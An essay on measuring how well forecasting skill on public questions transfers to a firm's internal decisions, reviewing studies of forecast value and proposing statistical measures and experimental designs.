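Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, distinguishes three meanings of a good weather forecast. Consistency is how well the forecast matches the forecaster's beliefs, quality is how well it matches what happens, and value is how much it benefits people who use it to make decisions. A's forecasts have higher quality by the usual measure, but B's have more value to the firm with the machines. Murphy warned that value doesn't rise in proportion to quality, and may even fall as quality rises if a single number is used to measure all aspects of quality.

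In *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill*, Raeth and Ludwig tested whether more accurate forecasts lead to better decisions. They used two real forecasting systems, the European weather center's physics-based system and Arches, an AI model trained on past weather. Each produced 50 possible versions of the weather in Europe, up to 15 days ahead, throughout 2021. Raeth and Ludwig then simulated users who always chose the action with the lowest expected cost.

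In the first task, a farmer decides whether to protect a crop from frost, and the cases differ only in the temperature that kills the crop. By a standard measure of accuracy, the two systems were about equally good at forecasting temperature 15 days ahead. Using Arches cut the farmer's costs by up to 15% for hardy crops, which die only in severe cold, but raised them by up to 11% for sensitive crops, which die in mild cold.

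The second task was deciding whether to protect people from heat. The systems again had similar accuracy, but ten days ahead, Arches cut costs by up to 9% when only very high temperatures were dangerous. In the third task, a wind farm operator promised to deliver a certain amount of power and paid a penalty for falling short. The systems' costs were almost the same. Raeth and Ludwig suggest this is because the operator's choice depends on the whole range of wind speeds, much as a general accuracy score does, whereas frost protection depends on a range of only a few degrees.

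The largest differences come from the most extreme of many settings, and Raeth and Ludwig invented the costs because they could not find any published cost functions for such decisions. They also checked the two systems against different records of the actual weather, which may explain part of the gaps. But there is good mathematical reason to expect such reversals when two forecasters have similar overall scores. The best AI forecasters and superforecasters now have similar scores on public questions, so a small lead on a leaderboard is weak evidence of which would serve a particular firm better.

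Retail provides similar evidence. Theodorou, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2025), in *Forecast accuracy and inventory performance*, simulated stock orders using sales data from the M5 forecasting competition. Accuracy mattered more when holding stock cost at least as much as losing sales. When lost sales cost more, the most accurate forecasting method was not always the best for the business, particularly for products that sell only occasionally. This is probably because a shop trying to avoid empty shelves has to prepare for unusually busy weeks, and a method that forecasts typical weeks well can forecast busy ones badly.

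### Have forecasts changed what organizations do?

These calculations assume that people act on the forecasts they receive. Companies' own accounts contain a few examples. *Betting to Improve the Odds* (Lohr, 2008) describes an internal market at the electronics retailer Best Buy on whether its first store in China would open on time in December 2006. The price fell from $80 to between $40 and $50, and the store opened late, in January. Lohr reports that the warning helped prevent further delay but doesn't say what managers did differently. He also reports that an internal market at Hewlett-Packard predicted memory chip prices up to 70% more accurately than the company's usual models. A researcher there said such forecasts could improve purchasing, but the article reports no savings.

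Public agencies have produced better evidence because researchers could compare cases with and without a forecast. In *Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms*, Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues (2022) worked with a US city's restaurant inspectors, who normally choose which restaurants to visit. For four two-week periods, inspectors received lists that mixed their own top choices with those of two algorithms. One algorithm averaged each restaurant's past violations, and the other combined that history with data from the review site Yelp.

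The algorithms picked restaurants with over 50% more violations than the inspectors' own choices had. But inspectors were only half as likely to visit a restaurant that an algorithm had recommended as one they had ranked highly themselves, so much of the gain was lost. Glaeser and colleagues looked for benefits that might justify the inspectors' choices, such as less travel time or fewer overdue visits, and found little sign of any. Distrust of algorithms is an unlikely explanation because the department had not told inspectors where the recommendations came from. The simple algorithm was nearly as good as the sophisticated one, so a department that wanted safer restaurants had more to gain from getting inspectors to follow the recommendations than from improving them.

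Some departments may be reluctant to restrict inspectors' choices. For the published version of their study, Kim, Glaeser and colleagues (2024) interviewed staff at 55 inspection departments, all of which gave inspectors considerable freedom to choose.

People willing to follow a forecast may still have to learn from experience whether to trust it. *What is the true value of forecasts?* models users who learn this way and finds that they benefit less than the standard calculation assumes. The shortfall is greatest when the forecasts are moderately good and the threshold is neither very high nor very low. Firms may well be in this position. B's advice on the machines is also hard to trust at first, because nine out of ten inspections find nothing wrong.

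A forecast can also change behavior in unintended ways. In *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment*, Arni and Körtner (2026) studied 3,183 job seekers and 86 caseworkers at employment offices in the Swiss canton of Fribourg. An algorithm predicted how long each job seeker would be unemployed, and caseworkers saw the prediction for a randomly chosen half of their clients. The canton wanted caseworkers to give more help to people likely to be out of work for a long time.

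Caseworkers who saw the predictions gave more attention to clients predicted to find work quickly, and more often met them a second time within a month. These clients left unemployment faster. Arni and Körtner think the caseworkers were protecting their reputations. Supervisors reviewed results, and if a client predicted to find work within 90 days took longer, it would look like the caseworker's fault. Caseworkers who hadn't seen a prediction did not favor the clients they themselves expected to find work quickly, which supports this explanation.

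The same could happen with internal project forecasts. If a market gives a launch a 90% chance of being on time, the launch's manager can no longer blame a delay on bad luck, and may take staff from a project that everyone already expects to be late.

The Swiss algorithm was also very inaccurate. It explained less than 1% of the variation in how long people were unemployed, compared with 3.3% for the caseworkers' own forecasts. When it predicted 100 more days for one client than for another, the actual difference averaged about four days. The fact that a forecast changed people's choices is therefore weak evidence that it was accurate.

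The most encouraging case is from child protection. *Better Together?* (2025) describes an experiment on 4,681 reported families in which some groups of workers could see an algorithm's estimate of the risk that a child would end up in foster care. Arni and Körtner list it among the studies in which an algorithm's information improved results. *Better Together?* reports signs that the workers redirected investigations towards children in more danger, regardless of the algorithm's estimates. If so, the forecast helped even though workers did not simply follow it, perhaps because it left them more time to think about what the algorithm had missed.

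### Is accuracy still necessary?

People who sell or study forecasts are partly right if they reply that accuracy may not be enough to improve decisions, but that no forecast can be valuable without it. A forecaster who gives every machine the same 5% risk can help a firm decide whether to inspect all its machines or none, but not which ones to inspect. If one forecaster causes fewer costly mistakes than another at every threshold, no firm following a threshold rule should prefer the other on those questions.

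But the forecaster with the better Brier score may not be better at every threshold, even on the same questions. Suppose B had said 1% for the 50 riskier machines instead of 10%. B's Brier score on the machines would have been 0.049, slightly worse than A's 0.048. A firm that took the 1% literally would have inspected nothing and lost 100. A firm with a record of B's earlier forecasts would have noticed that about one in ten of these machines fails, inspected all 50 and spent 50. B would have been less accurate than A on the questions that mattered, but this firm would have spent half as much with B's forecasts as with A's.

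An organization can therefore often correct poor calibration if it keeps enough records. It can't correct poor discrimination this way, because no adjustment to A's forecasts would show which machines to inspect. A single score combines the two. Murphy and a co-author (1992) argued that only the full record of forecasts and outcomes completely describes a forecast's quality, and that the forecast's value generally depends on all of that record.

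Some decisions don't need calibrated forecasts. Perdomo (2024) notes that over half of US public schools use early warning systems to decide which students get scarce counseling. A school with 30 places needs to know which 30 students are most at risk, and it would choose the same ones if every probability were half as large.

Forecasts can also score badly because the question was too narrow. The Australian weather research center CAWCR describes a model that predicts scattered thunderstorms in the right region but the wrong spots. Its forecast fails most standard tests but would help someone who has to warn the whole region. A forecast of clear skies over the Sahara is accurate but almost useless. Similarly, a firm might learn a lot from a forecaster who correctly expects trouble with a supplier but names the wrong part.

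CAWCR also points out that forecasting an event too often can be justified when missing it would be costly, while Raeth and Ludwig note that no biased forecast can lead to lower costs on average than an unbiased one. Both can be true because the first point applies to yes-or-no forecasts and the second to probabilities. A manager who hears "10%" can judge whether an inspection is worthwhile, but one who hears only "it will probably be fine" cannot, so a forecaster limited to yes or no has to lean towards warnings when a miss would be costly. Palmer and Richardson compared the two kinds of forecast on whether more than 5 mm of rain would fall in a day, in Europe in summer 2014. The single best guess had no value to users who would act at a very low probability of rain or only at a very high one, while the probabilities were useful to a much wider range of people. A status report that says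 a project is "on track" is likely to have the same weakness, however often it turns out to be right.

Some benefits of forecasting don't depend on accuracy. Lohr describes an internal market at InterContinental Hotels in which more than 200 technology staff proposed 85 ideas and bet on which were best. The company began two projects as a result. It judged the bettors by how well they agreed with the other bettors, so nobody's forecasts were tested against events. *Experience from hosting a corporate prediction market* (2013) also emphasizes benefits beyond the forecasts. These benefits are a poor reason to pay for a forecaster with an excellent public record, because an organization might get them from a suggestion box or a well-run meeting.

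## How to express the transfer gap as a number

An organization can measure the transfer gap in three ways. The level measure is how much of a forecaster's advantage over a simple benchmark disappears on internal questions. The rank measure is the correlation between people's public and internal accuracy. The value measure is the money the organization loses, at its own decision thresholds, because a forecaster does worse on its questions than on public ones. These measures can give different results. For example, if everyone does worse inside the firm but the best forecasters stay best, the level measure shows a gap and the rank measure shows little or none.

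### Level: how much of the advantage is left

Suppose a forecaster has a Brier score of 0.15 on public questions and a worse 0.22 on a firm's internal ones. Some of the difference may come from harder questions. The simplest way to allow for this is to compare the forecaster with a rule anyone could follow, such as always forecasting the base rate, on the same questions. If 30% of the public events and 40% of the internal ones happen, that rule scores 0.21 and 0.24. The forecaster's advantage over it is 0.06 on public questions and 0.02 on internal ones, so the transfer gap is 0.04. The other 0.03 of the difference reflects harder questions.

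The firm should take its base rate from earlier projects. In *Who has the best probabilities?*, MacKay (2025) warns that honest forecasts may no longer earn the best expected score if the benchmark depends on the outcomes being scored. He also warns against expressing the advantage over the benchmark as a percentage of the benchmark's score. Always forecasting the base rate scores 0.25 where it rains on half of all days but 0.09 where it rains on one day in ten, and dividing by the smaller number magnifies every difference in skill. Subtracting the scores avoids this but is still only a rough fix, and it is least reliable when the two base rates are far apart.

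The firm could instead use its usual forecast as the benchmark, such as the project manager's date. This would show whether the forecaster improves on what the firm already has, which it needs to know before paying for one. But public questions have no project manager, and the nearest equivalent, a crowd's median or a market price, is usually much more accurate. A forecaster who barely beats the crowd on public questions could easily beat an optimistic manager inside the firm, and the gap would look negative even if the forecaster had become less accurate.

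### Separating skill from difficulty

A benchmark is not enough when people answer different questions. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* includes a proof that someone with an average Brier score of 0.16 can expect to improve it by skipping every question whose true probability lies between 20% and 80%. An employee who forecasts only safe projects would benefit in the same way. The usual solution is to estimate everyone's skill and every question's difficulty together, as the model in *An IRT forecasting model* does. In its simplest form:

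score = overall average + forecaster effect + question effect + chance

A computer finds the effect for each forecaster and each question that together best fit all the scores. Lower scores are better, so good forecasters have negative effects and hard questions have positive ones. The benchmark ForecastBench uses a version of this method, which Murphy describes in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*. This version subtracts a question's estimated difficulty from the forecaster's score and adds back the average difficulty. If a typical forecaster scores 0.25 on a question and 0.15 on the average question, someone who scores 0.20 on it gets an adjusted score of 0.10 (0.20 − 0.25 + 0.15).

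The adjustment works quite well in simulations, where the Forecasting Research Institute found a rank correlation of 0.91 between adjusted scores and true skill, compared with 0.64 for plain Brier scores, according to Dominus. On ForecastBench's market questions, the market price's error is used to measure difficulty, which makes it possible to compare forecasters who answered different questions.

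A firm usually has no such price, so it has to compare forecasters through the questions they share. To rank employees on internal questions, it needs a chain of shared questions linking them. If Ann and Bob answer some of the same questions, and Bob and Carl answer some others, the model can compare Ann with Carl. To find out whose accuracy drops more on internal questions, the firm needs the same people to forecast both public and internal questions. If Ann's score worsens by 0.07 and Bob's by 0.03 between the same public set and the same internal set, Ann's drop is 0.04 larger, however hard the questions were.

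Overlap between people, however large, cannot reveal a loss that everyone shares. If every score worsens by 0.05, the internal questions may be harder or everyone's skill may be less useful inside the firm, and the model fits the data equally well either way. To tell these apart, the firm has to assume that something is equally good in both settings. The calculation above assumed this of the base rate rule, so the 0.04 is only as reliable as that assumption.

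The model also assumes that a hard question is equally hard for everyone. Dominus found that this isn't true even on ForecastBench. On questions where the market's Brier score was 0.10 worse, the average forecaster's was only about 0.07 worse. Forecasters therefore look better relative to the market on hard questions without being more skilled. The problem is probably larger inside a firm, where a launch question may be easy for an engineer who saw a test fail and hard for everyone else. The firm could estimate difficulty separately for insiders and outsiders, but it would then need several forecasters from each group on every question.

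A report of the transfer gap should also include the raw differences, not just a published index. Dominus calculates that the superforecasters' index on ForecastBench's market questions fell by 4.7 points in four months. Their forecasts hadn't changed, but newer questions had raised the average difficulty used in the index.

### Rank: correcting the correlation for luck

For the rank measure, the firm calculates each person's adjusted public and internal scores and correlates them. Luck affects both scores and so makes the correlation smaller than the one between people's underlying skills. The standard correction uses the reliability of each score:

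corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(public reliability × internal reliability)

Suppose the observed correlation is 0.25, the public scores have a reliability of 0.7 and the internal scores 0.3. Dividing 0.25 by the square root of 0.7 × 0.3, which is about 0.46, gives a corrected correlation of about 0.55. The underlying skills may therefore be fairly strongly correlated even though the scores are only weakly correlated.

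To estimate reliability, the firm can split each person's questions at random into two halves and correlate the scores. If one question has reliability *r*, a standard formula from psychological testing gives *n* questions a reliability of *nr* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*). In the Good Judgment Project, halves of about 21 questions had a correlation of 0.75, according to Atanasov and Himmelstein, which implies a reliability of about 0.12 for a single question. The table uses 0.12 and assumes a true correlation of 0.55 and a public reliability of 0.7.

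| Internal questions per person | Reliability of internal scores | Correlation the firm would expect to see |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.35 |
| 20 | 0.73 | 0.39 |
| 40 | 0.85 | 0.42 |

A firm that tests people on five internal questions might conclude that public skill hardly carries over, even though the rows differ only in the number of questions. Karvetski and colleagues found an even larger difference in the same tournament. Forecasters' accuracy in one season correlated at 0.70 with their average accuracy in the next, but at only 0.13 with the accuracy of a single forecast. A firm can therefore learn very little about someone's forecasting skill from one product launch.

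Internal scores may be less reliable than assumed in the table. Atanasov and Himmelstein explain that easy questions can't distinguish good forecasters from very good ones. If everyone gives a nearly finished project a 95% chance, asking about ten more like it won't help tell the forecasters apart.

The correction removes the bias caused by luck but magnifies the remaining uncertainty. With 50 employees, the 95% confidence interval around an observed correlation of 0.25 runs from about −0.03 to 0.49. The corrected interval runs from −0.07 to 1.08, which covers everything from no transfer to perfect transfer. With 400 employees, the corrected interval would run from 0.34 to 0.74.

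Testing only top forecasters makes transfer look weaker than it is, because their public scores are too similar to predict much. If public and internal scores follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.40 among all forecasters, the correlation among the top 2% by public score is only about 0.14. A firm that hires ten superforecasters and finds that the best of them in public isn't the best internally has learned almost nothing about transfer. To measure it, the firm would also need to test mediocre forecasters.

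### Value: the loss at the firm's own thresholds

A better forecast helps only when it changes a decision, so the value measure counts the costs of decisions. Suppose warning customers about a late launch costs $20,000, and a late launch without a warning costs $100,000. The firm should warn them whenever the chance of a delay is above 20%. If four of ten launches are late, always warning costs $200,000, never warning costs $400,000, and warning only about the four late ones costs $80,000. Without forecasts the firm would always warn, so the most that forecasts can save is $120,000. If a forecaster puts the chance of a delay above 20% for seven launches, including all four late ones, the firm warns customers about those seven and spends $140,000. This saves $60,000, half of the possible saving.

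The firm can then apply the same costs and threshold to the forecaster's public record, preferably to questions with a similar base rate. If the forecaster would have achieved 75% of the possible saving on those questions, the value gap is 25 percentage points, or $30,000 for every ten launches.

This calculation is worth doing twice, once with the stated probabilities and once after correcting their calibration from the forecaster's past record. If the correction removes most of the value gap, the firm can keep the forecaster and correct the probabilities.

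The value measure is the most useful of the three to a manager but the least precise. It shows a difference only when the forecaster's estimate and the firm's usual forecast fall on opposite sides of the threshold. If that happens on one question in ten, 40 questions a year give four informative cases, and a single missed delay could turn a saving into a loss.

### How many questions it takes

The level measure also needs a lot of data. The number of questions required to detect an average difference *d* between two forecasters' scores is about

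*n* = 7.84 × (*s* ÷ *d*)²

where *s* is the standard deviation of the difference on a single question. The 7.84 comes from the usual standards, a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of noticing a real difference.

MacKay shows that *s* is at most the typical distance between the two forecasters' probabilities. If one forecaster says 40% and the other 60%, one gets a Brier score of 0.16 and the other 0.36, depending on the outcome, so their scores always differ by 0.2. Detecting an average difference of 0.02 between forecasters who are usually this far apart takes 784 questions, or almost 20 years at 40 questions a year.

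The best measured value of *s* is much smaller. Dominus compared superforecasters with the market price on 57 ForecastBench questions and found a lead of 0.0173, with a confidence interval from 0.0016 to 0.0354. This implies an *s* of about 0.065, which would cut the requirement to 83 questions, or about two years. But those superforecasters had seen a recent market price and often stayed close to it. An outsider without the project file and a manager who knows its contents will usually disagree more than that.

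| Standard deviation per question (*s*) | Questions to detect 0.02 | Years at 40 a year | Questions to detect 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.065 (superforecasters against a price they had seen) | 83 | 2 | 14 |
| 0.10 | 196 | 5 | 32 |
| 0.20 | 784 | 20 | 126 |

One firm can therefore expect to detect a large gap but not a small one. Small effects are hard to detect even in research that uses far more questions than most firms have. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) tested whether AI models forecast better after deliberating, using 202 questions from a Metaculus tournament. Under the logarithmic rule, the smallest effects its experiments could reliably detect ranged from 0.023 to 0.061, depending on the setup, and all four observed effects were smaller than that.

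A commenter on *Comparing two forecasters in an ideal world*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, asks whether a difference that 100 questions can't reveal is worth caring about. It is if it could change a decision. MacKay calculates that someone whose forecasts are always ten points off still has a 16% chance of beating a forecaster who knows the true probabilities over 100 questions. If a firm should inspect any machine with more than a 5% chance of failing, a forecast of 2% when the true chance is 12% would be expensive, because the firm would skip an inspection it needed. If no decision depends on a ten-point error, the firm can stop comparing the forecasters and choose the cheaper one.

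The firm may need more questions than the table shows, because the transfer gap is the difference between two advantages, one public and one internal, and carries the uncertainty of both. The public record adds negligible uncertainty if it covers thousands of questions. If it has only as many questions as the internal record, the firm needs about twice the table's number of both public and internal questions.

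Internal questions are also rarely independent. *What a Forecasting Leaderboard Can Establish* (2026) treats results from the same data source as related and bases its margins of error on the number of sources. In a firm, a project is the equivalent of a source. Suppose a firm's 40 questions a year come in groups of five from eight projects, and the results within a project have a correlation of 0.5. The 40 questions then give as much information as about 13 independent ones, so the two years in the first row of the table become six.

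### Pooling data from several firms

Firms could combine their results if they asked the same type of question, such as whether a project will finish by the date set when managers approved it. Twenty firms with 40 questions each would have 800 in a year. But the gap probably differs from firm to firm, which limits what more questions can do. If the true gaps have a standard deviation *t* across *F* firms, and each firm has *n* independent questions, the margin of error of the average gap depends on

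standard error = √((*t*² + *s*²/*n*) ÷ *F*)

With *t* at 0.03 and *s* at 0.2, the standard error is 0.010 for ten firms with 400 questions each and 0.007 for forty firms with 40 questions each, even though the forty firms have fewer than half as many questions in total. Recruiting more firms is therefore better than asking the same few firms more questions.

A hierarchical model uses the pooled data to improve each firm's estimate. It assumes that the firms' gaps vary around a common average and shifts each estimate towards that average, moving it further when the firm has less data. Suppose a firm with 40 questions measures a gap of 0.06 and the average across firms is 0.02. With the figures above, the firm's own data get 47% of the weight, so the model's estimate is about 0.04.

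Pooling usually improves the estimate of the gap for a typical firm but can make it worse for an unusual one. If engineers at one company hide bad news more than engineers elsewhere, the model will attribute part of that company's large gap to chance. Pooling also can't correct for which firms take part, and firms proud of their forecasting are probably more willing to share their scores.

### Splitting the gap into causes

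The firm can't tell from a single figure what to fix. Public and internal questions differ in topic, available information, wording, time horizon and what forecasters gain or lose by being honest. To estimate the effect of each difference, the firm has to compare two sets of forecasts that differ only in that respect.

| Cause | Comparison |
|---|---|
| Topic | Public questions about world affairs against public questions about companies |
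| Information | The same internal questions, answered with and without the project file |
| Question form | The same outcome as a yes-or-no question and as a number or date |
| Horizon | The same question, forecast six months and one month ahead |
| Incentives | The same people's anonymous forecasts against those they give their managers |

Question form can matter even when nothing else changes, as Lee and colleagues found when some AI models that ranked well on yes-or-no questions ranked lower on numerical ones about the same simulated world. To account for how far ahead each forecast was made, *LLM-as-a-Prophet* suggests comparing it with the market price at the same moment, since the price reflects how predictable the event was by then. A firm could use its official forecast from that date in place of the market price. It should also use the same scoring rule in both settings, because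 Schuler and colleagues found that rules that take timing into account change which forecasters look best.

The separate effects of topic and information may not add up to the total loss. Suppose outsiders have an advantage of 0.06 over the base rate on public questions about politics that they can research fully. Changing only the topic reduces this to 0.05, removing only the information reduces it to 0.03, and doing both reduces it to 0.01. If the firm counts topic first, topic accounts for 0.01 of the loss and information for 0.04. If it counts information first, information accounts for 0.03 and topic for 0.02. Averaging over both orders gives 0.015 for topic and 0.035 for information, which add up to the full loss of 0.05.

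These averages, called Shapley values, come from the theory of how to share a team's winnings. Five causes can be ordered in 120 ways and have 32 combinations to test, so a firm would do better to test only the two or three causes it suspects most.

Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, use the same averaging to explain why one group forecasts better than another. They illustrate bias, information and noise with two tosses of a fair coin, where the event is two heads and the base rate is 25%. A forecaster who sees the first toss says 50% if it lands heads and 0% if it lands tails, and this variation comes from information. One who sees neither toss but wrongly believes that the coin lands heads 60% of the time always says 36%, which is bias. One who mistakes an unrelated toss for the first also says 0% or 50%, but this variation is noise because it has nothing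 to do with the outcome.

In the full model, *Z* is the sum of all the evidence for and against an event, and the event happens if *Z* is above zero. *Z* has a variance of 1, and the forecaster acts on *F*, an impression of *Z*.

- Bias is the average of *F* minus the average of *Z*.
- Information is the covariance of *F* and *Z*, from 0 for someone who knows nothing to 1 for someone who knows everything.
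- Noise is the variance of *F* minus the information.

Satopää and colleagues compared forecasts from the Good Judgment Project made 30 days before each question's answer was known. Superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.08 on 140 questions, against 0.19 for untrained people working alone. Lower noise accounted for about half of their lead, lower bias for about a third and better information for about a sixth. This is mildly encouraging for transfer, because lowering noise doesn't depend on private facts. But the superforecasters worked in teams, which also reduce noise. They also became more biased than ordinary trained teams about ten days before the answer, perhaps because they pushed their forecasts towards zero to climb the rankings.

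To explain a transfer gap, a firm could fit the model twice, once to public questions and once to internal ones, with employees and outsiders as the two groups. If the outsiders' information falls sharply on internal questions, they need access to the project file. If their bias grows, the firm can correct for it once it has enough past forecasts. If their noise grows, the firm can average more forecasts. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää et al., 2021) found that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise, while prediction markets also reduce bias and make better use of information.

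The model needs more data than most firms have. Satopää and colleagues used between 87 and 191 questions for each comparison, usually with more than 50 forecasters per group on each question. The model also assumes that a group's bias, information and noise are the same on average for every question, which is doubtful for a firm that mixes product launches with hiring decisions. Pooling launch questions from many firms would come closer to meeting both requirements.

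## Studies that would measure the gap inside an organization

To measure the gap, a firm has to collect forecasts in a way that rules out most other explanations for a difference in accuracy. No organization appears to have published a full comparison of the same forecasters' accuracy on public and internal questions, but several have done part of the work.

### The same people on matched questions

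The most direct study would have the same employees forecast pairs of questions for a year. Each pair would have one public and one internal question, with the same kind of answer, a similar base rate and the same time to run. For example, a question about whether a city will open a railway station by the end of June could be paired with one about whether the firm will open a warehouse by then. Because the same people answer both, the study would test whether those who do well on public questions also do well on internal ones.

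GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, already has most of what such a study would need. *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) describes 660 forecasts that GiveWell's researchers made about their own grants, and a staff tournament on elections, Olympic wins, celebrity couples and GiveWell's own figures. GiveWell has also posted some of its internal questions on Metaculus for outsiders. Comparing each researcher's accuracy on grants and in the tournament would take little extra work, though some tournament questions, such as those about celebrity couples, are very different from forecasts of a charity's milestones.

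The main resource needed is staff time. If 60 employees each answer 30 pairs of questions and spend ten minutes on each question, they use 600 hours. The results can mislead if the pairs are badly matched, which can happen if a question-writer doesn't know that the warehouse has a planning dispute. Employees may also try harder on internal questions if they think their managers are watching.

### Changing what outsiders know

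To find out how much of the gap comes from missing information, a firm can give skilled outsiders the same internal question alone, with a one-page brief, or with the full project file. Project staff answer it on the same day. The improvement from the file shows how much the firm's documents help the outsiders. If outsiders with the file still do worse than the staff, the staff probably know something that nobody has written down.

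People can't forget a file they have read, so each outsider should see a question in only one form, chosen at random. The same AI system can answer all three forms, because it can start each one with no memory of the others. This makes AI much cheaper to test, and most of the remaining cost is clearing confidential documents for use.

Giving a forecaster more documents doesn't always improve the forecast. Karkar and Chopra (2025), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, found that adding news improved AI forecasts in some subjects and worsened them in others. The models gave too much weight to rumors and recent events, and drifted away from the question's definitions. A project file contains plenty of rumors and recent updates, and usually the manager's target date, which a forecaster may simply copy. For public questions, where AI systems can copy market prices, Paleka and colleagues suggest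 openly giving the systems the crowd's forecast and measuring how much they improve on it. A firm could likewise give forecasters the manager's date and measure how much they improve on it.

### Replaying past decisions

A firm can get results in weeks by testing forecasters on finished projects. It restores each project's file to how it stood on a chosen day and gives it to forecasters who don't know what happened. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this kind with 1,417 questions about public events, in which AI agents did their research offline in a fixed collection of 15 million documents. That test can detect a difference of 0.004 in Brier score, but a firm with 100 finished projects could detect only much larger differences.

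The greatest risk is that the files reveal the outcome. A folder called "lessons learned" or a budget edited after the deadline may give it away. Backups from the chosen day are therefore safer than files someone reassembled from memory. The firm can also ask a person or AI system to guess the outcomes from file names and dates alone. If the guesses beat the base rate, the files reveal too much. An AI model may also have been trained on text about a well-known project, and long-serving employees will remember how it went.

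Hindsight can affect the questions too. Someone who knows that a supplier went bankrupt may ask whether it would, although nobody thought to ask at the time. Researchers can avoid this by asking the same question about every project approved in a given period. They have to include cancelled projects, whose files are the most likely to be missing.

### A ladder of questions

A firm can also move in steps from the questions that public platforms ask to those its managers ask, changing one feature each time.

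| Question | What changes |
|---|---|
| Will the central bank cut interest rates by June 30? | Starting point |
| Will a named rival release its product by June 30? | The topic |
| Will our product ship to paying customers by June 30? | Some information becomes private |
| If we hire two more testers, will it ship by June 30? | A condition |
| If we hire two more testers, will the launch go well? | The wording becomes vague |

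Alexander describes a shorter series of questions for AI forecasters, from ordinary questions to conditional ones to questions about cause and effect. The firm should look for a remedy at the step where accuracy falls most. For example, if forecasters do well until the fourth question, better access to documents won't help much.

The firm has to write several versions of the question for every project, and should give each version to different people so that nobody's answer to one influences their answer to the next. The order of the changes between versions also affects the result, so a second group should get them in a different order. The last change is the hardest to interpret because judges have to decide whether the launch "went well". If two sets of judges often disagree about the same launches, some of the apparent loss of accuracy comes from the judging.

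### Forecasts for a random half of decisions

The previous designs don't show whether forecasts improve decisions. To test that, a firm can collect forecasts for, say, 80 similar decisions and show them to managers for a random half. It can then compare the results of the two halves and check the accuracy of all 80 forecasts. Arni and Körtner's experiment with Swiss caseworkers used much the same design.

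Researchers have run larger trials on forecasting itself. *Rationalizing Firm Forecasts* reports on a five-year survey of sales forecasts by more than 6,000 US firms that included four randomized trials. Helping firms use their data and paying them more for accuracy improved forecasts modestly. Training firms and prompting them to think through contingencies had no measurable effect. The plan for a trial called *Does Manager Forecasting Matter?* named accuracy as a main outcome, and productivity, growth, revenue and survival as secondary ones. Listing outcomes in advance makes it harder for researchers to search afterwards for one that happened to improve.

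With 40 decisions in each half, the firm would reliably detect only effects of at least about 0.6 standard deviations, which is large for a business decision. Managers may pass the forecasts to colleagues in the other half, which would make the benefit look smaller. Managers who receive forecasts may also do better only because an extra document made them reconsider the decision, so those in the other half should receive a one-page summary without a forecast. The firm should leave out decisions where withholding a warning could put someone in danger.

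### Worlds that can be replayed

A firm can't rerun a product launch to see how a different decision would have turned out, but researchers can replay a simulated world. IARPA proposed this in 2017 for a program in which forecasters would read reports on computer-played games of *Civilization*. Lee and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute now use Freeciv, a similar free game. In their first version, published in June 2026, they let the computer play to turn 60, gave forecasters a written report on the game and asked what would happen later. They then copied the saved game, changed one thing, such as giving a civilization 500 more gold or making it a republic, and played on to see what would happen with that change.

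Another test checked whether AI models were reacting to the change or only to the word "if". When a question had conditional wording but nothing in the game had changed, one model's Brier score was almost the same, at 0.165 against 0.169. It worsened to 0.360 when the civilization became a republic.

In the larger November 2026 version, Lee and colleagues replayed each saved game 1,000 times with different random events. If something happens in 700 replays, its true probability is about 70%, and a forecast of 60% has a squared error of (0.6 − 0.7)² = 0.01. Scored against a single outcome, the same forecast would get 0.16 if the event happened and 0.36 if it didn't, depending mostly on luck. Removing this luck greatly reduces the number of questions needed to compare forecasters.

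This version uses Freeciv for ordinary conditional questions. Forecasters learn one true fact about what happens after turn 60 and answer again. The fact may be a symptom of something else, just as a manager's decision to delay a faulty product is a symptom of the fault. To test cause and effect, Lee and colleagues use a disease simulator. They vaccinate 25%, 50% or 90% of the population on day 21 and compare the result with the same outbreak without vaccines.

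The forecasters see only a report, while the true probabilities depend on everything in the simulation, so some of their error is unavoidable, as it would be for an outsider without the project file. Lee and colleagues suggest varying how much forecasters can see, which would test the effect of private information in a setting where the true probabilities are known. In the disease simulation, a standard epidemic formula that used only the report beat 17 of the 24 AI models, so most of the models could have done better with the same information.

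Skill in a simulation may not carry over to real questions. Models' simulation scores had a correlation of 0.90 with their Metaculus ranking but only 0.37 with ForecastBench. Once Lee and colleagues allowed for the models' general ability, neither correlation was clearly different from zero. Models did make the same error in both settings, setting their high estimates too low for distant dates in Freeciv and in forecasts of historical US measles cases. There is almost no evidence about people yet, since the only human trial had ten participants.

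Alexander notes that the loss of accuracy from ordinary to conditional questions could be similar in a game and in real life, even if the game is easier to forecast. That is plausible for the part of the loss that comes from the logic of conditional questions, but a game has no employees with a reason to hide bad news. A laboratory experiment can include that incentive. In Dianat and Siemroth's *Improving Decisions With Market Information* (2019), a manager made a decision that depended on the state of a project. Only the workers knew that state, and they could reveal it by trading in a prediction market.

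### Forecasts that change the result

Suppose a launch will be late without extra engineers and on time with them, and managers add them only when the forecast chance of a delay is above 50%. No forecast can then be right, because a forecast of 80% leads to a launch on time and a forecast of 20% leads to a late one. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, show that a correct forecast does exist if it is conditional on the action through which it affects the result. Here, a forecaster could say that the chance of a delay is 100% without extra engineers and 0% with them.

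Scoring such forecasts is still difficult because the firm sees the result of only the action it takes. Suppose a product has a 60% chance of meeting its sales target if it launches in June and a 5% chance if it launches in September, and managers pick the date with the higher forecast. If a forecaster reports these chances honestly, managers launch in June and the forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.24. If the forecaster instead says 0% for June and 5% for September, managers launch in September and the expected score improves to about 0.05 (lower is better), even though the advice is much worse. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules can't rule this out in general. One of their remedies is to reward forecasters partly for the result the firm wants and partly for accuracy.

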